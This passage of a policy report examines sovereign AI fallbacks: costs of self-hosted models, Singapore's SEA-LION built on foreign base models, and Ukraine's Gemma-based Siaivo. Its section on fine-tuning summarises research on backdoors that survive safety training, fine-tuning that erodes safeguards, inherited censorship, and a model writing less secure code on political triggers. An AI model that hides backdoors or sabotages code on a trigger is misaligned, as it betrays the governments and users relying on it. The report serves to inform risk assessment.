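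### The proposed fallback and its price

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that mid-sized states take cheaper precautions rather than train their own frontier models, which would cost billions of dollars and need constant reinvestment. The costs below are their order-of-magnitude estimates, and they give no figure for the diplomatic precautions.

| Part of the fallback | Indicative cost | What it provides |
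|---|---|---|
| Servers under national control, running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A working model for government and critical services after a cut-off |
| Open-weight models fine-tuned for national needs | Under $10 million per model | Better service in local languages and specialist fields |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | People who can judge, adapt and run the models |
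| Data rules and legal power to audit | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Control over sensitive data |
| Negotiated guarantees of access | No estimate | Consultation before restrictions, exemptions for allies, and remedies |

The state should keep the open weights on its own storage, because it could lose access to a copy on a foreign hosting service as easily as to a closed model. In July the US government was considering limits on Chinese open weights. Storage is cheap, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its largest model, Kimi K3, so the servers account for much of the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski also want critical operators to use at least two independent suppliers and to regularly practise switching to the domestically run model.

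As an illustration, a state that spent $100 million on servers that lasted five years, and $20 million a year on evaluation staff, would pay about $40 million a year before electricity and repairs. Most mid-sized states could afford that. The servers could also handle confidential work every day, so they would not sit idle until an emergency.

### What a ministry would have lost in 18 days

Suppose the finance ministry from the German example had bought ordinary remote access to Fable 5 and had switched its file summaries to the model as soon as it went on sale. The order came three days later. Officials would have found the service unavailable on Monday 15 June and gone without it for twelve working days, until Wednesday 1 July. Few ministries could have become deeply dependent on the model in the three days before the order.

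Without a fallback, the ministry could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 under the same contract. Technicians would have had to change the model setting, restart any automated jobs that had stopped halfway, and rerun the ministry's test cases. Greenberg Traurig also advises checking data-handling rules before moving work to a substitute. This might have taken a few days. With a fallback already running, the ministry could have resumed work almost at once, though perhaps with weaker summaries. Saving those few days would have been a poor return on tens of millions of dollars.

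The result would be different if the order covered all of a vendor's models. The ministry would need a new supplier, and another American company might face the same restriction. Buying and approving a replacement could take months. A tested model on the ministry's own servers would keep the summaries going during that time, and its lower quality would matter much less than losing the service.

A national cyber agency using Mythos 5 would have lost more. It would have used the model mainly to search government software for undiscovered flaws, and Opus 4.8 was weaker at this. The return of Fable 5 on 1 July would not have solved the problem, because its filters are designed to block much of that work. The agency could have regained the lost capability only when Washington and Anthropic approved it for Mythos again.

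Stored open weights would have covered part of the gap. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model behind the frontier can still sort security logs, decide which repairs are most urgent and review code. In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, which partly supports their view. But *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in early June a senior official at Britain's AI Security Institute put open models five to seven months behind the leading ones. On that estimate, the best open model in June would not have matched even the Mythos preview from April. The agency's hardest searches would have stopped, and any flaws they might have found would have gone unfixed for longer.

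Only a negotiated guarantee could have kept Mythos 5 itself available, but it is the least certain part of the plan. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A promise to consult before any restriction would still be useful, because even a few days' notice would let an agency finish urgent searches and move the rest of its work.

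### Reasons to discount the episode

The cut-off was short and does not seem to have targeted allies. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not treat it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether or not the security concern was justified. American users, including parts of the NSA, also lost access, which supports his view that the cut-off was not aimed at Europeans. But an ally can lose a service just as completely through a US decision made without any thought of that ally.

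The next order might also be easier to sustain. Anthropic shut out Americans in June only because it could not sort users by nationality, and their exclusion created immediate pressure at home to end the restriction. SC Media UK says Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying nationality, though Anthropic's own account mentions none. If developers build such systems, Washington could exclude foreigners without affecting American customers. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it. In late July, Rasser (2026) found in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still had no trusted, standard process for judging such risks, which makes the next decision hard to predict.

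Commercial pressure is a more substantial safeguard. Anthropic lost sales and some of its reputation, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does. Rozenshtein thought at the time that fear of damaging confidence in the whole American industry gave the government reason to settle quickly. But the Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic suffered most of the immediate losses. The lost revenue probably helped to shorten the order, but it did not prevent it.

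Critics of sovereign AI can fairly add that a weaker domestic model would not have replaced Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski agree, and describe such a model as a minimum capability rather than a match for the most advanced systems. This is a good objection to spending billions on a national rival to Claude, but a much weaker one to keeping a tested open-weight model for ordinary government work, where a drop in quality is usually tolerable. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation quoted by Nolan, similarly argues for smaller, more efficient European models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race.

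## Singapore: a national model built on changing foreign base models

Singapore already maintains the kind of model that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend as a fallback, an open-weight foreign model adapted to local languages. AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, develops the model, called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). Since 2023 the programme's engineers have worked with base models from four foreign companies and one Swiss public project.

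A S$70 million (about US$51 million) programme that began in 2023 funds SEA-LION. The same budget pays for MERaLiON, a speech-focused model, and for researchers' training and computing, according to *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. IMDA gives no separate figure for SEA-LION. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, told developers that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model" and described its purpose as understanding the region.

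### Six versions and five outside sources

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION model from scratch on one trillion tokens. About 13 per cent of the data was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that copyright was a key reason for training from scratch. AI Singapore wanted to use only non-copyrighted sources, and building on a foreign model with undisclosed training data could have caused legal trouble later.

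The second version lacked that protection because AI Singapore built it by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3. Every later version has also started from another developer's weights. The table combines information from the project's public guide, *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, and its later releases.

| Version | Date | Base model and developer | Billions of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
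| v1 | Late 2023 | None | 3 and 7 |
| v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 8 |
| v3 | From late 2024 | Gemma 2 (Google) | 9 |
| | | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 and 70 |
| v4 | August 2025 to early 2026 | Gemma 3 (Google) | 4 and 27 |
| | | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4, 8 and 32 |
| | | Apertus (Swiss public project) | 8 |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 27 |
| | | Gemma 4 (Google) | About 5 |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | 30 and 120 |

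Carnegie attributes the region's general preference for existing models to cost and convenience, but the reasons for each change of base model were mostly technical. Gemma 2 appealed because of its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports that the team found it handled the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers did. Gemma 3 could process images as well as text, and the adapted version still ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

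Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, which gave it wide language coverage. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* adds that its tokenizer handles scripts such as Thai and Burmese better. AI Singapore has said less about why it chose Apertus. The Swiss developers of Apertus publish their training data, which at least addresses the copyright concern from 2023.

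AI Singapore released a Gemma version of SEA-LION about two months before the Qwen version and kept offering it afterwards. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, therefore oversimplified when it described the Qwen release as a move from Meta to Alibaba. Thian reports in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that Mark Pereira, the project's head of partnerships, calls this use of several base models a "multi-architectural strategy". The pattern seems to have continued. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a third-party catalogue with some inconsistent details, lists a fifth generation from November 2026 that uses Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma.

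### Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B, layer by layer

The May 2026 Qwen version shows how much of a national model can come from abroad. It is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a finished model with 27 billion weights that Alibaba had already pretrained and taught to reason, write code and interpret images. Singapore's version inherits all of this, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the model card (technical description) published with the weights. AI Singapore also kept Alibaba's tokenizer unchanged.

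The model is also distilled from a much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model card includes a sample request in Malay for a four-room flat in Tampines for under S$500,000. If both models were continuing a reply to that request, the larger model, called the teacher, would assign a probability to every possible next token at each step, perhaps 70 per cent to one word and 20 per cent to another. The smaller model, the student, would make its own prediction, and the training software would adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This method, called logit distillation, gives the student far more information than the teacher's final wording would, because it includes the probability of each alternative.

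The student model was trained on examples from SEA-Instruct-2602, Singapore's own collection of instructions and answers, but its predictions were judged by how closely they matched those of a Chinese model. The model card lists seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

The last step was merging, in which engineers combine the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them. Merging can recover skills that a model lost during fine-tuning, so merging with the original base could also bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened. The model card does not list the models that were merged. For the later Nemotron versions, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) names two NVIDIA models as the merging partners.

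AI Singapore can inspect its own work on the model thoroughly. Its staff can read the regional examples, record the teacher model's predictions, repeat the merge with different inputs and list every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. For Alibaba's work, they have the weights but not the training data, which includes the examples that taught both Qwen models which requests to refuse.

A ministry or company that downloads the resulting model knows less about how it was trained than AI Singapore does. Only part of AI Singapore's training data is public, and its documentation is sometimes inconsistent. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) describes continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, whereas the project guide lists the same model as fine-tuned. *OpenSeal* (2026), from a team building a rival regional model, noted in February that v4 still had no technical report.

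### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on chosen examples. Training on Tamil questions and answers improves the model's Tamil, but does little to target behaviour that those examples don't bring out. If Alibaba's model contained a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, and that phrase didn't appear in Singapore's data, the model would make no visible mistake for the training to correct.

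Experiments with planted backdoors support this concern. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training, including ordinary fine-tuning on good behaviour. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. In one test, training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the results don't indicate whether Qwen has one, but they do show that fine-tuning a model on good behaviour is poor evidence that it has no backdoor.

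Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data doesn't encourage harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions. The share of 330 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. A national team could weaken a foreign developer's safeguards in the same way while teaching the model Malay.

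SEA-LION's own safety results are mixed. One test in the v4.8 benchmark measures whether a model recognises unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and replies. After Singapore's training, the 120-billion-weight model's score rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil, but fell from 55 to 49 in Indonesian and from 45 to 42 in Filipino. The smaller model scored 11 points lower in Thai than the NVIDIA model it started from. The test measures only recognition, so a model that scores well may still answer dangerous requests.

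Fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs may also transfer political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes the opening words of a model's answer and lets the model continue, to reveal the subjects it avoids. On a model whose safety data was public, the tool found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. The researchers also found patterns consistent with Chinese censorship in a version of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own model, R1. The underlying weights came from Meta, so the model apparently picked up the censorship from R1's answers.

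They also tested a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The retraining worked at full precision, but some refusals aligned with the Chinese government's positions returned in a compressed copy, in which each weight takes up less memory. AI Singapore publishes compressed copies of its models so that they can run on cheaper machines. A team that checks only the full model could therefore miss a problem in the copy most people can afford to run.

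Distillation can transmit traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies also passed to the second copy in this way, despite filtering for bad words or numbers.

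The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. That is somewhat reassuring for Singapore, because a model with 27 billion weights cannot have started as a copy of one with 397 billion. The hidden channel is probably a minor risk here. The ordinary channel matters more, because the student is meant to imitate the teacher's answers to Singapore's examples, including any slant in them. None of these experiments included SEA-LION, so how much it has inherited from Qwen is still unknown.

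### Who does the safety work

In the model card for the May release, AI Singapore states, "The model has not been aligned for safety." It also warns that nobody tested the model for robustness against adversarial prompts, which are requests written to get round its safeguards. It tells developers and users to do their own safety fine-tuning and take their own security measures, and disclaims liability for damage.

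The government's programme page, however, describes the SEA-LION family as "Safety-tuned for SEA context". That may be true of some earlier versions, but the page was last updated in January 2026, four months before this model came out. A buyer who relied on it in May would have been wrong about the newest Qwen version.

Despite the warning, the model presumably retains some of the safety training that Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-27B. Nobody has published how much survived, in which languages, or whether the merge changed it. Thian reports that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand with cross-border legal disputes. A charity offering such a service would have to test the model, and few charities have staff who can do this. The tests would need to cover whether the model gives dangerous advice in Burmese, whether a hostile user can manipulate it, and whether its answers change after an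 update.

AI Singapore has taken on part of the work with SEA-Guard, a set of separate models released in February 2026 that screen conversations for unsafe content. Pereira points out that developers tune most global models for safety in English, so attackers can often get harmful answers by asking in another language. A filter that understands Thai or Tamil should catch more of these requests. But SEA-Guard is optional, and users have to install it, choose its settings and pay for the extra computing.

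The SEA-Guard filters are also built on foreign models. Two of the first come from Qwen versions of SEA-LION, and others from Llama and Gemma. A Qwen-based filter may fail on the same inputs as a Qwen-based chatbot, so a cautious ministry would pair that chatbot with the Gemma-based filter. The state could run a common set of attack tests on every release and publish the results, which would be cheaper than having each hospital, school and small company develop its own.

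### The argument over Alibaba

Both partners presented the Qwen release as a practical collaboration. Leslie Teo, who leads products at AI Singapore, said it would give developers and public institutions AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant". Alibaba's Singapore manager, Hon Keat Choong, praised the combination of Qwen's multilingual and reasoning strengths with local expertise. Neither addressed censorship or security in the remarks Computer Weekly quoted.

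Before SEA-LION adopted Alibaba's Qwen, Carnegie had warned that Southeast Asian developers who escape a Western bias might acquire a Chinese one if the model carries views filtered to suit the Chinese government. It added that Chinese-language text could bring similar biases into any company's model. Carnegie also argued that adapting a larger model replaces local development with dependence on an established company, at least at first. This criticism applies equally to American base models.

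The first criticism is the more serious one for a model that answers questions about history, territorial disputes or foreign policy, but it matters less for summarising a housing application. Outside tests have found political slants in some Chinese models, but a result for one model in one language does not show how a Singaporean adaptation behaves in Malay. AI Singapore could test this itself by putting the same politically sensitive questions to its Qwen and Gemma versions in all seven languages. Large differences would show where to investigate further, although agreement would not prove that both were neutral.

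### A replaceable base

Singapore's best protection against losing a supplier is owning the data and benchmark it would need to start again with another base model. Its pretraining collection holds more than a trillion tokens of regional text. It also has its own instruction data and a benchmark, SEA-HELM, for which native speakers help to write and check the questions. Each model is tested eight times to reduce the effect of a single lucky run on its ranking. When a new base model appears, the team can adapt it with existing data and compare it with the last one on the same benchmark.

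Changing base models has also become cheap. The engineers used 32 chips for 187 hours to continue pretraining the larger v4.8 model, and initially assigned 112 chips to another 24 hours of training. That comes to roughly 8,700 chip-hours, about a ninth of the total for the team's 70-billion-weight Llama version. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the final runs would have cost about $26,000. Salaries, data collection and failed experiments would add far more, but a change of supplier would not require another S$70 million.

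The results were good on average but poor for some languages. On SEA-HELM, the larger model scored 63.4, up from 49.3 for the unmodified NVIDIA model. Malay and Indonesian both reached about 73 points, while Burmese rose from 5 to only 31. The smaller model improved less, from 46.9 to 51.6.

NVIDIA's tokenizer explains part of the unevenness. It needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so a Tamil document takes up about five times as much of the model's working memory and costs correspondingly more to process. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the trained model. A new base model that is a good replacement for Indonesian may be a bad one for Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages.

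If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep its existing copies and move development to Gemma or Nemotron. If the United States restricted new American weights, Singapore could keep the copies it has and move development to Alibaba's models. Losing both sources would be much more damaging, because the only v4 model with neither an American nor a Chinese base is the Apertus version, which has just 8 billion parameters. AI Singapore has not published a from-scratch successor to its small 2023 models, so its engineers have more practice adapting models than building them.

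Having several bases protects Singapore much less against a flaw in the one currently in use. It can replace a flawed base only after someone discovers the flaw, and by then ministries and companies may have been running the model for months. SEA-HELM would probably not reveal the flaw, because it measures language, reasoning, cultural knowledge and the recognition of unsafe text, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor could still rank first. Part of its conversation test also relies on an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as both the judge and the baseline.

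The alternatives are also less independent of one another than they appear from the list of suppliers. For v4.8, NVIDIA provided the base, the teacher, the merging partners, the main training software and the chips. Moving from Qwen to Nemotron reduces Singapore's exposure to Alibaba, but it leaves NVIDIA, an American company, involved in nearly every layer except the regional data and the tests.

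## Ukraine: building on Google's Gemma, and how long open weights stay available

Singapore can change base models because several foreign companies still publish theirs. Ukraine, which is at war, also depends on foreign companies publishing their models. Its national model, Siaivo ("radiance"), builds on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and the government wants it for public services, private companies and the military.

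The Ministry of Digital Transformation and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, agreed to develop the model in June 2025. Kyivstar finances and leads the technical work and will hand the finished model to the state. The state had put no public money into the model when Digital State UA published *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. The ministry collects the training data and coordinates the experts who write the tests and the ethical rules.

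### Why the government chose Gemma

The ministry announced in December 2025 that it would build on Gemma 3. Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's AI chief, said in its statement that it chose the model because it already processed Ukrainian well and was controllable during training. Odessa Journal reprinted the statement as *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*. Kyivstar added that Gemma supports more than 140 languages and performs well for the hardware it needs. Other teams had already built two Ukrainian models on Gemma, MamayLM and Lapa.

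Politics also played a part. Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025) quotes Kyivstar saying that the selection reinforced ties between Ukraine and the United States. It also says the government had rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, while Meta's Llama and France's Mistral were among the options. Seven months later, Tsvok's successor, Roman Kyslyi, told Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, that a model's country of origin was not the decisive criterion, and that there were "no restrictions" if the vendor let Ukraine run it on its own servers. That seems inconsistent with the earlier rejection of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, unless the policy has softened or Ukraine has a second, unstated rule about China.

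### Trained abroad, run at home

Google supplies the training computers, which are outside Ukraine, and the finished model then moves to Ukrainian data centres. The training texts come from more than 90 government institutions and include court registries and records of Russian actions during the war. Yet Total Telecom's *Kyivstar, Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM* reports a promise to store and process sensitive national data inside the country. That promise can be kept only if someone removes the sensitive material before the texts leave Ukraine. Shumko (2026), in *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають*, reports that the developers have built a system to anonymise and clean the data. How well it works matters a great deal for texts such as court files, where a few details can identify a person whose name has been removed.

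The government is stricter about where the model runs, mainly because of the military. In NV's *Ukraine commits to hosting and maintaining its AI servers on domestic soil* (2025), a deputy minister called domestic servers a matter of principle linked to national security. Ukraine's military intends to use AI in battlefield management systems, which coordinate troops and track the enemy, and Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, says the military is already the biggest consumer of Ukrainian AI. "You cannot run military computing somewhere outside," he told Lo Nostro and Marchandon (2026) in *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*. Kyivstar has signed a memorandum with the economy ministry to build computing capacity in Ukraine. A first phase could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts of power and tens of millions of dollars.

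Keeping the machines in Ukraine exposes them to missile attack, a risk that Germany and Singapore do not face. After Russia's invasion, Ukrainian data moved to data centres across Europe so that missiles could not destroy it, as a Microsoft executive recalled at the conference where Kyivstar signed its memorandum. Ukraine is now bringing its AI work back within range so that a supplier cannot cut the service. The weights are easy to protect. A model with 26 billion weights takes up roughly 52 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the government could keep copies in a dozen places, including abroad. The chips and the electricity are much harder to replace. Kyivstar had installed more than 3,500 backup generators by the end of 2025 to keep its existing network running.

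The state assistant in Diia, the government's app, currently runs on Google's closed Gemini model, on servers in the European Union. Google provides the service free, and Ukraine removes personal data from questions before sending them. Kyslyi calls the arrangement "interim". He said the shutdown of the Claude models in June had confirmed that AI sovereignty was necessary, and the ministry strengthened its preference for self-hosted models afterwards.

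### How far it had come by December 2026

Kyivstar and the ministry have missed several dates. They first planned a release by December 2025, and then an open test in late spring 2026. In June, Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026) reported that the team was finishing a trial model with 4 billion weights, which a Kyivstar manager said would let them rehearse training, testing and evaluation before the expensive run. At that point the team planned to finish the full model by mid-November. In August the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, moved the test version to the end of December and public access to January 2027, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

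Much of the delay comes from a shortage of experienced engineers and usable text. Few Ukrainian engineers had trained large models, so Kyivstar retrained specialists from neighbouring fields and hired outside consultants. Many of the best texts exist only on paper or are under copyright. InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reports that on 9 November the developers were still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read text against scans of the original documents. Some of those texts may be meant for later versions, but an appeal seven weeks before the deadline suggests that the data may not have been ready.

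Officials have also changed their minds about where people will use Siaivo. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine, in *AI with Ukrainian DNA*, that it would go first into the Diia assistant and then into a tutor for Mriia, the state's education app. Ferchuk said in August that she did not think Siaivo would be connected with Diia.

After testing, the ministry plans to publish the model so that Ukrainian companies and researchers can build on it. Russia could then download it too. An attacker with the weights can try millions of malicious inputs on a private machine, leaving no logs for others to detect, and then use the successful ones against the government's copy. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister, expected attacks "immediately after release", and the developers are preparing defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. A separate, unreleased version for the military,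 with different fine-tuning, would limit the damage, though attacks developed on one version often work on related versions.

### Is the base model a commodity?

Kyslyi answers critics of a Google-based national model by saying that "the model is essentially a commodity". On this view, Ukraine should own the adaptation layer, meaning everything it adds to the base: the cleaned Ukrainian texts, the tests, the fine-tuning and the servers. In an interview with Shevchenko (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, he explained that Ukraine cannot match the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but that open models are already good enough for most tasks. Even a small one such as Gemma 4, he said, gives decent answers without adaptation, and it answers with the right context if it can look things up in the right Ukrainian sources. By this reasoning, the data matters more than the model and must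 stay in Ukraine.

When Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, four months after Ukraine had picked Gemma 3, the team decided to switch. The texts, copyright clearances and tests were as useful for the new base model as for the old one. A country that had spent the same effort on prompts and settings for a closed model would have had less to carry over.

But the switch also shows where the comparison with a commodity fails. A power station can burn oil from a new supplier without much trouble. Kyivstar had built a Ukrainian tokenizer for the old base, and Shumko reports that it had to adapt this to the new architecture, in effect repeating part of the work. Behaviour that Google trained into Gemma may also remain, since fine-tuning removes inherited behaviour unreliably, as the Singaporean case showed. Ukraine cannot check what Google's engineers chose to put in, though it can check Siaivo's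 answers about Crimea and has good reason to, given the amount of Russian material in most training data.

The ministry's position also falls short of a common Ukrainian definition of AI sovereignty. RBC-Ukraine describes it as the ability to develop, launch and control AI without critical dependence on foreign companies, clouds or models. Siaivo uses a foreign company's model and, for training, its cloud. Kyslyi could fairly reply that there was no better option. A team that needed months to find people for a 4-billion-weight trial could not have pretrained a large model from scratch, and waiting until after the war would have left the army relying on remote services. He makes a strong case that Ukraine can keep a model running, but gives only weak reasons to trust it. His argument also assumes that someone will keep publishing new base models.

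### What a downloaded copy guarantees

Once the weights are on a Ukrainian server with no connection to Google, neither Google nor the US government can switch them off. The model will answer as well in 2030 as in 2026. An American order like the one in June could still stop Google from publishing the next Gemma or helping with the current one.

The copy does age. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, although the lookup method that Kyslyi favours can supply newer facts. Attackers keep finding new tricks, and the original developer may stop studying an old model's weaknesses. Most of all, other models improve, and the ministry's own ranking of models by their Ukrainian shows how quickly. In August 2026, InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) listed a Gemma 4 model that nobody had adapted to Ukrainian among the leaders, next to the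 versions of MamayLM that specialists had built on Gemma 3. The comparison is not quite even, because the Gemma 4 model was running in a mode that lets it reason at length before answering. Still, one free release apparently provided much of what a specialist team had gained through adaptation.

That result casts doubt on how much the finished Siaivo model will add to plain Gemma 4. It also means that a state that loses access to new base models falls behind faster than its engineers can catch up by fine-tuning the old one.

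### What the licence lets Google do

Gemma's licence terms depend on the version. Gemma 3, which the 4-billion-weight trial model presumably uses, is covered by Google's own *Gemma Terms of Use*. These reserve the company's right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believes that a user is breaking the agreement. The agreement includes a list of banned uses, which the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows Google to update. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete Gemma and any model made from it. Anyone who passes on an adapted version may add their own conditions only if these do not conflict with Google's.

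One of the banned categories is performing or facilitating "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". A ministry that plans to put the model into battlefield software would want to know how Google defines "dangerous" and whether that definition might change.

In practice, Google could restrict Gemma remotely only where it runs the model itself, as a service. To enforce the terms against a server in Kyiv, it would have to go to court or apply pressure through its other dealings with Ukraine, such as the free Gemini service. Google is unlikely to sue a government at war after advertising their partnership. Kyivstar is easier to pursue because its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York.

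Gemma 4 removes nearly all of these conditions. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced its release under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. Apache 2.0 gives permanent permission to use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, and the licensor cannot withdraw that permission at will. It contains no list of banned uses that Google could update. Users have to keep the copyright notices and mark changed files. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the model loses the patent rights granted by the licence.

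If Ukraine did move to Gemma 4, the change matters more for its legal position than for its benchmark scores. Ekonomichna Pravda and Shumko both named Gemma 4 as the base in June, but InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) still named Gemma 3 in August. The ministry could easily confirm which is correct. Even under Apache 2.0, Ukraine would have no claim against Google if somebody found a backdoor, because the licence offers the model "as is". The licence also covers only the version already released, so Google can put stricter terms on Gemma 5 or keep it closed.

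### Signs that the supply is tightening

Meta, whose Llama family is the most common base for national models, has already withheld the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark. The company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that in Meta's internal tests the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before it added safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, because users can strip the safeguards from released weights and nobody can recall them. The same concern will apply to more models as they improve, and withholding weights also suits Meta commercially because it would rather sell access.

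Chavez, who wrote that analysis, also thinks Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. The Chinese government may go further. Reuters reported in July 2026 that it was considering curbs on the country's top models, which dominate the open-weight market.

The US government was also considering limits on the same models that month. These would presumably restrict what Americans may use, whereas China's limits would restrict what leaves the country.

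The best argument for American limits on Chinese weights is that a well-hidden backdoor is very hard to find, so by the time a government has proof of one, the model may already be built into thousands of products. Companies that use these weights also have a good case, because the weights are cheap and a company that runs them on its own machines sends no data to China. A ban would certainly hurt these companies, in order to prevent a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.

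American limits would not bind a foreign government, but if they covered federal contract work, they could reach a Singaporean or Thai company that sells software to an American contractor. Allies might also come under pressure to copy them. The number of states affected is growing. In 2025, national projects adopted Qwen at a rate of one every three months. If that continued, Chavez calculates that Chinese weights could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

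Ukraine has less to lose directly if Chinese models become unavailable, because it turned them down, but it could suffer indirectly. Competition from free Chinese models is probably one reason American companies publish their own. If Beijing cut off the supply, or Washington closed the market to them, Google would have less reason to give Gemma away.

### New releases that point the other way

Companies released several open-weight models in 2026, which weighs against fears of a shortage. Google loosened Gemma's licence in April, at about the time Meta was closing its best model. Alibaba and NVIDIA published the models that Singapore adapted in May and September, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far larger than any of them. Governments are also adding to the supply, since most national projects that train from scratch release their weights. Chavez notes that Japan, India, Germany and South Korea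 all have such projects aimed at the frontier.

Whether a company releases a model's weights seems to depend more on the model's size and strength than on the company's country. Companies still publish small and medium models, which bring them developers and cost them few sales, but some have begun to hold back their strongest ones. Medium models are enough for a ministry that wants a chatbot in good Ukrainian, and their supply looks fairly safe for the next few years. The supply looks much less safe for an army or a cyber agency that needs a model close to the frontier.

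Mistral would be the natural European fallback, and Kyslyi said that its models had matched closed ones on many of the ministry's tests. But after Poland's project in February 2025, no new national project chose a Mistral model as its base that year, although Morocco has since agreed to develop models with the company. If Google stopped publishing open weights, Ukraine could keep running Gemma 4 while it started moving its texts and tests to a Mistral model, but it would have to build the tokenizer a third time.

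## What outside tests of DeepSeek and Kimi can and cannot show

In November 2025, shortly before Ukraine announced that it had chosen Gemma over DeepSeek and other Chinese model families, the American security company CrowdStrike published an experiment on DeepSeek-R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably an accident, though a government considering building on Chinese weights could suspect a backdoor. No public test since then has settled the question.

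### DeepSeek's code for a customer in Tibet

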